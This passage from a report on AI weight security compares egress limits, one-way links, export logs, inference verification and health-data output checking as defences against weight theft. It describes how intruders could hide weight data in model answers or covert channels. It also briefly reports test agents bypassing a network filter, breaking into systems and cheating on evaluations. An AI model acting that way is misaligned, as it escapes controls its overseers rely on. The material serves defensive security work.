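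A developer can move the quota to a gateway, a separate computer that all outgoing traffic has to pass through. The intruder then has to break into the gateway too. But a gateway runs complex software, accepts updates and often has the same administrators as the machines behind it. It also fails if it is misconfigured. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the Claude models that broke into real computer systems during testing had internet access because of a configuration error in an outside company's test environment. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had bypassed a filter on internet address lookups and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India.

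A physical limit does not depend on software in the enclave. If the transmitter on the outgoing line can send at most a million bits per second, an intruder can keep the line busy all day but cannot speed it up. A commenter on the Redwood Research proposal saw a bandwidth limiter's simplicity as a core advantage over other security measures. A simple device is much easier to check than a whole operating system.

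Some hardware limits are software settings. Many network cards let an administrator set a maximum speed, and an intruder who gains administrator rights can raise it. Physical limits are also vulnerable, because someone who reaches the device can replace it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses a related limit on traffic between groups of chips, and cautions that a limit meant to last decades would need to be more permanent than one based on networking equipment. An enclave's limit only has to last as long as the weights are worth stealing, so a sealed device and regular inspections may be enough.

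The limit also has to apply at an exit that all the machines share. Suppose a data center has 10,000 servers, each with its own outgoing line limited to 1 megabit per second. Together they could send 500 gigabytes, the size of the reference model at 4 bits per parameter, in less than seven minutes.

### What a slow link allows

A single 1-megabit-per-second link carries 125,000 bytes per second, or 10.8 gigabytes per day. It would take 46 days to carry the reference model at 4 bits per parameter and 11.6 days at 1 bit. The table compares this with other speeds, and its last column shows how long an honest team would wait for 300 megabytes of evaluation logs.

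| Link speed | Model at 4 bits (500 GB) | Model at 1 bit (125 GB) | Whole 10 GB cap | 300 MB of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 67 minutes | 17 minutes | 80 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 46 days | 11.6 days | 22 hours | 40 minutes |
| 10 kilobits per second | 12.7 years | 3.2 years | 93 days | 2.8 days |
| 1 kilobit per second | 127 years | 32 years | 2.5 years | 28 days |

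If link speed alone had to enforce a 10-gigabyte cap over two years, the link could run at only about 1.3 kilobits per second, and a team would wait three weeks to receive its logs.

Even 1 megabit per second is too slow for some ordinary work. A remote desktop session, in which a researcher at home sees the screen of a machine in the enclave, might use 2 megabits per second. Everything shown on that screen counts as an export, so one session would use up a 10-gigabyte cap in about 11 hours. Researchers who need to see a lot of data have to work on site or use a text-only connection.

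### Independent counters and one-way links

A developer can cap total exports by attaching a counter to the outgoing cable. A passive tap copies the signal to the counter, which adds up the bits and cuts the line when the total reaches the cap. The counter has no connection back into the enclave, so an intruder there cannot send it commands. A second counter on the same cable, from another manufacturer, protects against a fault or hidden flaw in one of them. Restarting the line could require two people to be physically present.

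An intruder cannot exceed the export limit but can still use it up by sending junk until the counter cuts off the line. Research then stops, and the developer has to treat the junk as if it contained weights, because the developer cannot prove that it didn't.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) describes a prototype that measures traffic between machines in an AI cluster, so that an inspector could tell whether the machines were training a model or only running one. The hardware counters registered changes almost instantly, but the monitoring software recorded them only every 15 seconds, and the researchers then averaged the readings over five minutes. Such an average hides short bursts, but a running total still includes them, so an export counter should report the total as well as the current speed.

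Sarbakysh and Moskvin also require the operator of a cluster to show that the monitoring covers every link and that nobody has altered the figures. Even an accurate counter will miss data that leaves through a cable nobody listed. Routine work can also exceed a limit. In their tests, running a model stayed below 1 megabyte per second, but loading it onto the machines exceeded that rate. An enclave can load a model without using its export budget, because the weights come in from outside. If the developer later wants to copy the weights to another site, it has to make an exception to the limit, which an intruder may be able to exploit.

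A one-way link, often called a data diode, has a light source at one end of a fiber and a light sensor at the other, with no path back. Security engineers use these links to bring data into a closed network without letting any out. Ordinary network connections send data in both directions even when a user only downloads. With common settings, the receiving computer returns an acknowledgment of at least 64 bytes for every two packets of about 1,500 bytes. Bringing 1 terabyte of data into the enclave would therefore send more than 20 gigabytes of acknowledgments out, twice the 10-gigabyte cap. A one-way link sends nothing out, but the sender can't confirm that a file arrived intact, so it has to send repeat copies or extra data for repairing errors.

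A second one-way link, pointing outward, can carry the exports. An outsider cannot use this link to send commands to an accomplice's software inside, but the link does not limit how much data leaves.

| Method | What an intruder who controls the enclave's computers can do | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Quota on the same computers | Change the count or switch the quota off | Nothing |
| Quota on a separate gateway | Attack the gateway or its administrators | The limit, while the gateway remains secure |
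| Physically slow link | Fill the link around the clock | Exports cannot exceed speed multiplied by time |
| One-way link into the enclave | Nothing over that link | No data leaves over that link |
| Independent counter that cuts the line | Use up the cap with junk | Total exports over that line stay below the cap |

The guarantees in the last three rows require that nobody tampers with the hardware, and they apply only to the line in question.

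### Anthropic's egress controls

Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It said they were one of more than 100 security controls, many of which follow the practice of other security-conscious organizations. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls this one "a more unique, experimental control".

Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had compromised much of the rest of its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights undetected. If monitoring shows unusual traffic, security systems can block it. As a side benefit, the project made engineers find out how data was leaving internal systems, since they had to know this before they could restrict it. Anthropic said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and that the controls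 were a step toward this. Its remaining work included reducing the number of exceptions and bypasses to its controls.

In its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report: Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic described the controls as limits on transfer rates that make stealing multi-terabyte weights "more time-consuming and detectable", and no longer called them preliminary. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), concern about AI hacking skills drove much of what changed in the company's August report, including its appendix on weight security.

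Anthropic describes a rate limit combined with detection, not a cap on the total data exported. It gives no figures, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take. The comparison with multi-terabyte weights may also overstate the protection. The reference model takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but a thief could take the tested 266-gigabyte version in less than a seventh of the time.

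These controls are part of a program to defend against criminals, activists, corporate spies and other attackers without a state's full resources. The program doesn't cover nation-state attackers or sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Interpretability researchers and embedded evaluators who work beside the weights could fit that definition, so an enclave for them would need stronger enforcement than Anthropic promises under this program.

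### What the SL5 standard specifies

The most detailed public specification of an egress limit is in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft dated March 2026. Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest of five levels that RAND defined, is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The draft compares such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Contributors to the draft include security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI, though contributing does not imply endorsement. Current best practice at AI developers does not reach SL5, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology's web page for the project behind the standard.

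The draft puts weight enclaves inside a larger protected network that has no outside connection. Someone who got the weights out of an enclave would still have to get them out of that network. The enclaves run only approved, digitally signed software. The hardware limit on outbound flow appears in control SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", which adds to an existing US government catalog of security controls. The limit has to hold even if nobody detects the theft.

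SC-7(10) also says this works only if the models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". If they are not, the developer needs other controls. A research enclave with a few gigabytes of exports easily meets the condition for the reference model. The condition is harder to meet in the draft's main use case, a developer close to automating AI research whose models might do a large share of its research and programming. If internal use reached 9 trillion output tokens a month, the earlier estimate for Google's coding tools, the text crossing the boundary would match the size of the 4-bit reference model in less than ten days, even after good compression.

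The draft recommends reducing this traffic by discarding a model's reasoning before its answers leave, combining results inside the enclave, and placing systems that need a lot of data there too. A highly capable model could also send out only a plan for an experiment, and less capable models outside would carry it out. Whether these measures reduce traffic enough depends on how much of the research the strongest model has to do itself.

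The task force has not chosen a speed limit, and an appendix lists the bandwidth thresholds among the open questions, to be set according to the model's size and the expected attackers. For the reference model, the link could run no faster than 16 kilobits per second to prevent a copy compressed to 1 bit per parameter from leaving within two years. If attackers could compress the copy to 0.1 bits per parameter, the limit would fall to 1.6 kilobits per second.

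Larger transfers, such as moving a model between enclaves, have to travel on encrypted storage devices with physical safeguards. This could make it impractical to train one model at several sites, because the sites need to exchange large updates frequently. The draft mentions a speculative alternative in which sites exchange updates once a day on physical media.

A thief who stole an encrypted storage device containing the full weights would need to export only the encryption key from the enclave. A typical key is 32 bytes long, which is too small for any practical cap to stop. The security of the shipment therefore depends on the key and the courier. The draft requires special hardware to hold the keys used by AI chips, and a developer would need similar protection for the keys to shipped weights.

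Brown and colleagues also propose limiting transfers between components inside the system. An intruder usually has to collect pieces of a large model from several machines before compressing them, so internal limits could slow the intruder down. But research and training move a lot of data between machines, so these limits have to be much looser than the one at the exit.

### What a complete export log contains

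The ledger of totals should be part of a log with an entry for each exported file, because the totals show how much data has left but not what it was. A developer will need to examine old exports if it later suspects a theft or learns of a better way to compress weights.

| Entry | What it records | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | An exact copy of the exported file | Investigators can examine it again with better tools |
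| Hash | A short fingerprint calculated from the file | Anyone can check whether another copy is identical |
| Size | Bits measured at the exit, including metadata | The running total depends on it |
| Origin | The machines, models and code that produced the file | The export counts against the right models |
| Requester | The person, project and stated purpose | Investigators can find related exports |
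| Approver | Who allowed it, when, and after which checks | The approver is accountable for the decision |
| Destination | The address or person that received it | The developer knows who has a copy |
| Retention | How long the entry must remain | Nobody can quietly delete it early |

A hash function turns a file of any size into a fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same fingerprint. If each log entry includes the fingerprint of the previous entry, someone who alters an old entry has to recalculate every later one to hide the change. An outside auditor who receives the latest fingerprint each day can detect the recalculation. A year of daily fingerprints takes up about 12 kilobytes.

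Anthropic uses a similar approval process for access to weights. An employee must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get permission from a second person, and the permission expires automatically. A developer could apply the same rules to exports, so that a thief who takes over one account cannot approve their own exports. The log should also record which version of a screening program checked each file. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires this for data coming into the protected network, so that staff can scan old data again when detection improves.

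Complete copies of the exported files take little storage, because the cap limits their total size. Under a 10-gigabyte cap, they all fit on a memory stick, and a million log entries with a kilobyte of details each would add about a gigabyte. The developer therefore has little reason to delete entries while the weights remain valuable, especially since recipients may keep their copies for just as long. Privacy law or an agreement with an evaluator may require the developer to delete personal data sooner, but the file's fingerprint and size can stay in the log.

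### Who guards the log

The log is itself a target because it holds unpublished results, possible trade secrets and the names of the people who approve exports, whom a thief might try to bribe or threaten. It also brings together files that went to many different recipients.

Stealing the log does not reduce the safety margin, because the margin is already calculated as if one thief had collected every export, and the copies in the log contain no more information about the weights than the exports did. This holds only if the log contains nothing else from the enclave. Refused files never left the enclave, so the developer should keep copies of them inside. If it stored 50 gigabytes of refused files in an outside log, a thief who broke into the log would gain up to 50 gigabytes that no counter had recorded.

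The people who run the enclave should not be able to edit the log, and the people who guard the log should not be able to approve exports. The equipment at the exit can send log entries over a one-way link to append-only storage. Reading a file's contents could require two people, with each reading recorded.

The developer could use the log to read outside evaluators' drafts about its failings. To guard against this, it could encrypt the contents of evaluators' files so that opening them requires both its key and one held by an independent party. It would still see each file's size, time and origin, which is enough to keep the running total. The staff or programs that review exports would have to see the contents before encryption, so encryption protects the archive but does not remove the conflict of interest in the review.

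### Exits that a byte counter misses

A covert channel is an unintended path for information, such as the timing of messages. Computer security specialists have long rated these channels by speed, because they can rarely eliminate all of them.

The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, set out rules of thumb for systems holding classified files. It classed a channel's rate as high above 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It considered channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. It recommended that systems be able, where possible, to record the use of any channel faster than one bit every ten seconds.

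At 100 bits per second, a channel carries 394 megabytes a year. That would be disastrous for a system that protects short secret documents, but it is only 4 percent of a 10-gigabyte cap. The cap makes a single slow channel easier to tolerate, but ten of them could carry 7.9 gigabytes in two years, leaving little for research. A developer can include known channels in the ledger by estimating the highest speed of each and subtracting its yearly total from the budget. The combined estimate will be too low if the developer has missed any channels.

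Delays are an effective remedy in a research enclave because most exports are not urgent. The exit equipment can collect finished files and send them at a fixed time each day, so no one outside learns exactly when a computer inside produced a file. A service that has to answer customers within seconds cannot hold its output this way.

Electronic equipment also gives off radio signals and draws varying amounts of power, and someone nearby may be able to measure both. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for shielded racks around the machines that process the weights, conditioned power supplies and protected cable routes. It bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from areas where people can reach protected information. Someone could otherwise record a screen with a phone camera, and that data would not count toward the export limit.

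Storage media are the largest gap. A fingernail-sized memory card can hold 1 terabyte, enough for two copies of the reference model at 4 bits per parameter. Broken disks and returned equipment may also contain weights, so a developer needs to destroy them on site. The draft standard requires entrances that admit one person at a time. It also requires two-person supervision, even for people with the highest clearance.

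People can also carry information out in their heads. This is a serious route for ideas and passwords, but not for the weights of a large model. Someone who memorizes a 1,000-digit number takes out about 415 bytes. At that rate, a thousand accomplices each making one trip a day would need more than 800 years to take out 125 gigabytes.

### Checking that the model really wrote its answers

A cap counts every exported bit as though a thief could use it, but inference verification makes many of those bits harder to use. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an intruder who controls the servers that run a model and hides pieces of the weights in the model's answers. A separate, trusted server recomputes a random sample of those answers and checks whether the model would have produced them.

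The check works because a model chooses its tokens using pseudorandom numbers generated from a seed. Running the same model again with the same prompt and seed should produce the same tokens. If an intruder changes tokens to hide data, the output will usually not match the rerun.

Honest runs do not match perfectly, because of the same rounding differences that complicate text compression. If the words "large" and "big" are nearly tied at one step, a tiny rounding difference could change the choice. The checking server therefore has to accept either word, and an intruder could use that choice to hide one bit. Rinberg and colleagues found that only about 2 percent of tokens were open to this kind of change, which would leave room for about 20 bits in a 1,000-token answer. An intruder free to choose any token from a vocabulary of 150,000 could hide about 17,000 bits in an answer of the same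 length.

The checking server reads the prompt and the finished answer together and calculates the probabilities for all positions at once, which is several times faster than generating the text again. It then scores each token by how likely an honest run with the same seed would be to produce it. It classes a very unlikely token as dangerous, or as only suspicious if the token was among the model's top few choices. The server must choose which answers to check secretly and at random, or the intruder could hide data only in the answers that nobody will check.

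The researchers tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculate that an undetected intruder could use less than 0.5 percent of the information capacity of the answers. This would make a theft at least 200 times slower, so in their example, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The 0.5 percent figure is an upper limit calculated from the tokens the checker would accept, not a result of testing particular attacks. But the researchers note that carefully chosen prompts might produce more near-ties than ordinary ones.

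The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate of less than 10^-2 (1 percent), but its introduction gives 10^-2 percent, a hundred times lower. If the rate applies to individual tokens, as the experiments suggest, a log of 115,000 tokens from an honest agent would trigger up to 1,150 false alarms at the higher rate and about 12 at the lower one. Security staff could investigate 12 alarms but would have to combine 1,150 into some overall score. Rinberg and colleagues leave the choice of score to the developer, because the best choice depends on whether an intruder spreads the data across many users or concentrates it in a few.

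The 200-fold slowdown from verification overlaps with the savings from text compression, so the two can't be multiplied together. If the 0.5 percent refers to the roughly 17 bits that a freely chosen token can carry, it comes to about 0.086 bits per token. A cap that counts compressed text already limits a thief to an average of 1.4 bits per token at the compression rate for chatbot conversations, so verification would reduce the usable amount about 16-fold. For the public service with 32 trillion output tokens a month, the time needed to export the reference model at 4 bits per parameter would rise from 2.7 days to about six weeks. That would give security staff time to respond, but it wouldn't make a lifetime cap workable.

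The method also depends on a log that records every prompt, answer and seed and that nobody can alter. The checking server must be uncompromised and hold its own copy of the model, which gives the developer another machine with weights to protect. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the intruder has no other way to send data out, such as through timing. The method detects hidden data but doesn't block it, though a developer could hold each answer until it passes the check and regenerate any that fail.

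A research enclave could apply this idea to more than chatbot answers. If a researcher submits a program that calculates test scores, a second machine could run it on the same data and release the scores only if the two results match. An intruder who had altered the first machine could no longer change the results freely. The check would not stop a researcher whose own program copies weights into its output, because both machines would produce the same stolen data. The developer would have to catch that by examining the program or its output before the output leaves the enclave.

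## Human checking of research outputs, as secure data services do it

For about two decades, staff at services that hold confidential health, tax and census records have checked the tables and charts that researchers want to take out. Some services answer within a few days. The staff mostly look for accidental disclosures, such as a table that identifies a patient. Checkers in a weight enclave would also have to find data that someone had deliberately hidden, which a person usually cannot see by looking at a file of numbers.

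### How researchers get access

The Office for National Statistics (ONS), Britain's statistics agency, runs the Secure Research Service, which holds detailed records with the names removed. The service has more than 6,000 accredited researchers, about 1,900 of whom are working on some 800 projects at any given time, according to ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025). ONS's *Accessing the Secure Research Service* explains that they work in secure rooms, in small booths called SafePods or, if their employer has approval, from an office or home. The UK Data Service's SecureLab offers similar access to its most sensitive data.

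The Federal Statistical Research Data Centers' *The Researcher Handbook* (2026) describes a network of secure sites that the Census Bureau and partner institutions run in the United States. According to the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Disclosure Avoidance Methods Handbook*, researchers take an oath to protect the data, and everything they produce from it stays confidential until the Bureau has reviewed it.

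OpenSAFELY, a platform for health records in England, gives researchers less access. They write code, the platform runs it on the records, and they see only the results.

Many of these services follow the Five Safes, a framework that divides data protection into five questions: whether the project is a proper use of the data, whether the researchers will follow the rules, how easily the data could identify someone, whether the environment prevents people from removing data, and whether the results could reveal anything confidential. Output checking deals with the last question, and it can be fairly light because the safeguards for the other four have already removed most of the risk.

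### One request from submission to release

Suppose a researcher using OpenSAFELY has counted hospital admissions for asthma by region and age group. The researcher first removes every count of seven or fewer and rounds the rest. If a table showed that one person over 90 in a small area had been admitted, neighbors might work out who it was.

The researcher then fills in a request that describes the variables, the number of people behind each figure, the protections applied and any related tables. OpenSAFELY's *Requesting release of research outputs* limits tables to 5,000 rows and files to 16 megabytes. Until the platform releases the results, the researcher may not read them aloud to a colleague or let anyone look over their shoulder.

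*Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025), from the Bennett Institute, the Oxford group behind OpenSAFELY, describes a process in which two trained checkers examine the files independently. The checkers have passed an exam and have experience in data science. Each one approves a file, asks for changes or rejects it, and the files leave only when both have approved them. SecureLab also uses two trained staff members, according to the University of Essex.

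Totals of money need a further check because one large contributor can dominate them. Suppose twelve companies in a town spend a total of £10 million on research. The largest spends £8 million, the second largest £1.6 million and the other ten £400,000 between them. The second largest can subtract its own spending from the total and conclude that the largest spends at most £8.4 million, which is only 5 percent above the true figure.

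*Understanding output checking* (Green, Ritchie and Smith, 2020), a report for the European Union's statistics agency, describes a rule against this. The contributors other than the largest two must add up to at least p percent of the largest. With p set to 10, the checker would refuse the table because those contributors spent less than the required £800,000. The total alone doesn't show whether a table passes, so checkers need the individual figures or proof from the researcher that it does.

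### When harmless tables reveal a person

A table can pass all of these checks and still reveal someone's details when combined with another table. Suppose a service has already published that 24 nurses in a town earn £35,000 on average. A second researcher asks to release the average for the 23 who work at the public hospital, which is £34,000. Both groups are well above a minimum size of 10. But the first group earns £840,000 in total and the second earns £782,000, so the one nurse who works elsewhere earns £58,000. A checker who knows about the first table has to refuse the second.

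Rounding helps hide individual values. If the service had rounded both averages to the nearest £1,000, each could be off by up to £500, so the nurse's salary could be anywhere from £34,500 to £81,500.

Checkers can more easily miss a disclosure that comes from combining three tables. Suppose one table shows that 45 people in a district have a certain disease, another that 24 of them are under 65, and a third that 20 of them are 65 or older and live outside the district's only village. No two of these figures are enough to identify anyone, but all three together show that exactly one person aged 65 or older in the village has the disease.

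Green and colleagues call this problem unsolvable in theory, because a checker would have to consider all past and future outputs. Even comparing a new table with past ones quickly becomes impractical. An archive of 10,000 tables contains about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three. Services therefore compare each new table with a limited set, such as recent tables from the same researcher.

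With enough tables, a computer can reconstruct whole records. Each published figure works like an equation in which people's characteristics are the unknowns, and the computer searches for a set of people that fits all the equations. Census Bureau researchers did this with the published tables of the 2010 census, many of which covered city blocks and similar areas with an average of 29 residents. The Bureau had applied its usual protections to those tables. For the 2020 census it switched to differential privacy, which limits the combined risk from all the published figures.

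A weight enclave's export ledger adds up the bits exported, so nobody has to work out what the files reveal together. Reviewers can then concentrate on whether each export makes sense.

### Fixed rules and checkers' judgment

A service can apply its rules without exception or treat them as guidelines. Under the second approach, which statisticians call principles-based, a researcher can ask to release a table that breaks a rule. The researcher must show that the table is safe and important to the work, and may make such requests only rarely. For example, DfE, the British education department, sets a minimum count of 10 for its data in the ONS service but may permit a lower count if the researcher justifies it.

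Fixed rules can't cover every case well. A rule against showing that 0 percent of a group has some characteristic would block a table showing that no 16-year-olds have university degrees, which reveals nothing. Researchers could also easily get around the rule by accident. In an example from Green and colleagues, the rule bans stating that nobody in a group went to college, but a table conveys the same fact by showing that 37 percent left school without qualifications and the other 63 percent have only school qualifications.

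Checking outputs by judgment takes longer than applying fixed rules and requires specialist training, according to the Bennett Institute's *‘Safe Outputs’ and Statistical Disclosure Control in OpenSAFELY* (2023), but it lets researchers make better use of the data. Fixed rules may also save less time and training than they seem to. *Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024), a guide based partly on a meeting of practitioners from 15 organizations, reports that services with fixed rules all make informal exceptions. These services still need trained staff, and they have no written criteria for who should get an exception.

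### Workload, delays and errors

The most detailed workload figures come from the Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023). Between July 2021 and October 2022, the service received 447 requests, with the monthly number rising from fewer than 10 to more than 40. Half of all requests contained five files or fewer. Checkers answered 49 percent of requests within two days and 91 percent within seven. When they timed 75 reviews, about 55 percent took less than 10 minutes and about 95 percent took less than 30.

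At that pace, checking would take very little of an AI developer's staff time. If each of twenty research projects sent two requests a month, and two checkers each spent half an hour on every request, the checking would take 40 hours a month, or about a quarter of one full-time job. But the OpenSAFELY figures are for summary tables and similar results. They also cover only the time until the checkers reply, so a researcher whose files need changes waits longer.

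Other services are slower. The ONS's *Service updates* asked researchers to allow at least 10 working days for clearance during high demand. The ONS has since introduced a single level of clearance to speed up the process, according to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* (2024). Northwestern University warns users of the American centers that clearance can take three weeks or longer. The table also includes the research environment for English health service data described in NHS Digital's *Output your results*.

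| Service | Rule for tables | Stated review time |
|---|---|---|
| NHS Secure Data Environment | Counts under 10 hidden, others rounded to the nearest 5 | 3 working days |
| OpenSAFELY | Counts of 7 or fewer removed, others rounded | Aims for 5 working days |
| ONS Secure Research Service | Minimum count of 10, with justified exceptions | At least 10 working days when busy |
| US Federal Statistical Research Data Centers | Intermediate and tabular output barred | Can take 3 weeks or longer |

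Most rejections have simple causes. According to OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests*, about 30 percent occur because researchers did not round counts, and about 20 percent because they did not properly remove small counts. Poor explanations account for 25 percent, missing background figures for 10 percent and unsupported file types for another 10 percent, so nearly half of rejections occur because checkers cannot properly assess the file.

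These figures cover only what checkers catch. ADRN, a British network for research on government records, reported very few problems in many years of managing research outputs. That is reassuring, but it includes only problems that somebody noticed. In their 2024 guide, Green and colleagues suggest recording how often one checker catches something the other missed, but add that services have not agreed on useful measures of performance.

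Services also differ in how much they check. In 2020, Green and colleagues found that many European services checked every output, while Denmark checked only random samples of experienced researchers' outputs and the European Central Bank trusted researchers to check their own. A few services limit how much researchers can take out instead of checking all of it. These limits are the closest precedent for an export cap, but according to the 2024 guide, nobody knows how well they work.

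### Semi-automated checking

Checking by two experts is expensive and can delay research. *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, describes a British project that attempts to remove this major bottleneck by having software do part of the checking.

A program cannot easily check a finished table, because someone would first have to specify what every row and column means, which Green and colleagues say would take more time than it saved. SACRO's software therefore checks the table as the researcher creates it. When the researcher enters the usual command for a table, the software calculates the result from the original data and tests it for small counts and dominance. It can hide unsafe cells, reject the table or record the researcher's request for an exception.

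The checker then sees the table with any problem cells highlighted, along with a recommendation and the researcher's comments. A checker who overrides the recommendation has to explain why (DARE UK, *SACRO*, 2024).

The software should apply simple rules more consistently than people do, but its value for combinations of tables is less certain. Green and colleagues cite a 2012 test in which tau-Argus, an older program for protecting tables, did not fully prevent people from calculating hidden values by comparing tables. Versions released since 2016 are supposed to have fixed this.

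In October 2024, the guide by Green and colleagues described such tools as not yet in operation. It recommended that they replace one of the two checkers for simple outputs, and that two people continue to review difficult ones. This advice was based on the tools' design, not on savings or error rates from routine use.

A weight enclave could use the same design for its most common exports. A researcher would ask for a standard result, such as average scores by model and task, and a trusted program would calculate it and write it in a fixed format. That program would have to run on a separate machine that an intruder in the enclave could not alter.

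### Exporting trained models from health data

The closest precedent for exports from a weight enclave is the case of a researcher who trains a machine-learning model on patient records, perhaps to recognize early signs of cancer, and wants to take the model out. The model may have memorized some patients' details, which someone could then extract, and a checker cannot find them by reading the model's weights.

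*GRAIMATTER Green Paper* (Jefferson, Liley and colleagues, 2022) sets out recommendations for checking these models. SACRO later built software that attacks a model before release to see whether it reveals its training data, and writes a report for the checkers. Researchers can also use "safe wrappers", versions of common training programs that warn against settings likely to make a model memorize records. In 2025 several of the same researchers presented another framework, RELEASE-AI, according to *GRAIMATTER guidelines and resources for AI model access*.

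These tools have not made the decisions routine. In their 2024 guide, Green and colleagues write that specialists broadly agree on which models are definitely safe and which are definitely unsafe, but that most are likely to fall in between. The guide advises researchers to talk to the service's specialists before training about the kind of model they plan to build and how people will use it. Use matters because a model is less risky if the service can monitor and limit users' questions than if anyone can question it without limit.

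OpenSAFELY is stricter and does not permit some machine-learning methods, partly because it believes no team has solved the problem of checking these methods' outputs.

Interpretability researchers would want to export similar objects, such as probes and feature dictionaries. The attack software would not help much, because it tests a model's behavior for traces of patients' records. A file exported from a weight enclave could work normally as a probe and still contain a compressed piece of the secret model. The advice on use is more applicable here, and it is another reason to keep dictionaries inside the enclave.

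### What a checker could judge in a weight enclave

Output checking in data services depends on trusting researchers. The 2024 guide lists among its assumptions that researchers do not falsify outputs to extract data and do not hide information in files. Green and colleagues consider both assumptions reasonable and supported by good evidence. OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* likewise treats the coefficients of statistical models as low risk if they come from "genuine analyses".

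A weight enclave has to plan for an intruder who breaks these assumptions, possibly without the researcher's knowledge. The usual rules would not help, because large counts can carry hidden data as easily as small ones. A privacy checker knows that a count of 2 is suspicious, but has no similar way to tell a number that only describes a benchmark from one that also encodes part of a weight.

Checkers could still judge whether a request makes sense. If a researcher asks to export 200 megabytes for a table of 30,000 results that should take up 3 megabytes, a checker can refuse without knowing what the extra data contains. A checker can also ask why a project about chatbot honesty needs thousands of probes from every layer.

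Judging a file's purpose is harder when the request is plausible. Many data services claim to check whether outputs fall within the approved project. Green and colleagues found two cases of outputs that fell outside it, both in obviously different subject areas. They point out that in a study of low pay, a checker could hardly argue that figures on housing or commuting were irrelevant. An AI developer's checkers would have the same difficulty with an interpretability project, where almost any measurement of the model could be relevant.

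The data services' records also don't show how often a checker would catch deliberate concealment, because these services rarely expect it. Review probably reduces the share of exported data that an attacker could use to smuggle out weights, but without a measurement of that reduction, a developer still has to count the full size of approved files against the limit.

### Smaller files, fixed formats and results rebuilt by staff

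Human reading is slow enough to limit exports more tightly than the cap does. At 250 words a minute, a checker needs 40 minutes to read a 10,000-word report of 60 kilobytes. One checker working full time would need nearly three years to read a 500-megabyte project budget of plain text, and more than 50 years to read the 10 gigabytes allowed by a larger cap.

If each of twenty projects instead exported one megabyte of text, each checker would need about 220 hours to read all 20 megabytes. The safety margin for the reference model would be 625 even at 0.1 bits per parameter. Checkers could not read gigabytes of transcripts at that pace, so evaluators would have to export only a selection or rely on software to check the rest.

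Data services already push researchers toward small, clear files. Under the *HBS Researcher Output Checking Procedures* (2026), the Honest Broker Service in Northern Ireland's health service can reject outputs that are not easy to understand. In 2020, Statistics Netherlands charged for larger outputs but cleared them for free if a checker could review them in less than half an hour. However, the NHS environment removed its limit of 1,000 rows and 30 columns in August 2025, according to the *Secure Data Environment roadmap*. A weight enclave would have more reason to keep such a limit, because file size matters there even if the contents look harmless.

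Fixed formats can remove much of the data that checkers cannot interpret. For example, 50,000 scores stored at 8 bytes each take up 400 kilobytes. If only the first three digits of each score are meaningful, 10 bits per score are enough, and the file shrinks to about 63 kilobytes. The developer could use a trusted program to round the scores and reject anything that does not fit the format.

Charts can shrink even more. OpenSAFELY recommends releasing the numbers behind a chart and drawing the chart outside, mainly because this makes checking and later corrections easier. A chart with twenty points takes up about 100 kilobytes as an image, but its values take up only 25 bytes at three digits each.

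Staff could also reproduce results themselves. Reviewers at ICODA, an international alliance for sharing health data, can, in exceptional circumstances, recreate the researcher's workspace, rerun the analysis and check that the results match those awaiting release (ICODA 2021). In a weight enclave this could be the normal procedure, except that a reviewer would also read the submitted code before staff ran it on a clean machine.

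The reviewer would mainly have to check whether the program has any reason to read the weights and whether it writes anything beyond the stated result. This is easier than judging a file of numbers, especially if the program is short and uses only approved libraries. A skilled programmer might still hide something from the reviewer, so the export cap remains necessary.

Running a large agent evaluation twice would be expensive, so staff could rerun only the last step, which turns stored transcripts into scores. An intruder who had altered the transcripts could then influence only the scores, and a table of rounded scores carries little data. Rebuilding trained objects such as dictionaries could cost as much as the original training, which is another reason to leave them inside the environment.

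### Whether review slows or steers research

Outside evaluators have good reason to worry about delays from this kind of review. A three-week clearance would take up half of Transluce's six-week visit to OpenAI. The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024) rules out rushed decisions for conferences or the end of a project, but an evaluator who has found a dangerous flaw may not be able to wait.

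Review can also influence what researchers study. CDC's *Output Policies and Procedures*, which covers American health data, requires outputs to match those described in the approved application and bars intermediate results. Under such a rule, an evaluator who applied to measure success rates might be unable to export evidence that agents cheated, like the evidence Kapoor and colleagues found in their logs.

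Checkers have an incentive to be too strict, because others are more likely to blame them for a leak than for a delay. Green and colleagues warn that this can lead to overprotection. They also note that government departments may be sensitive about results or about comments on their work. An AI developer reviewing a critical report about its own model is in a similar position.

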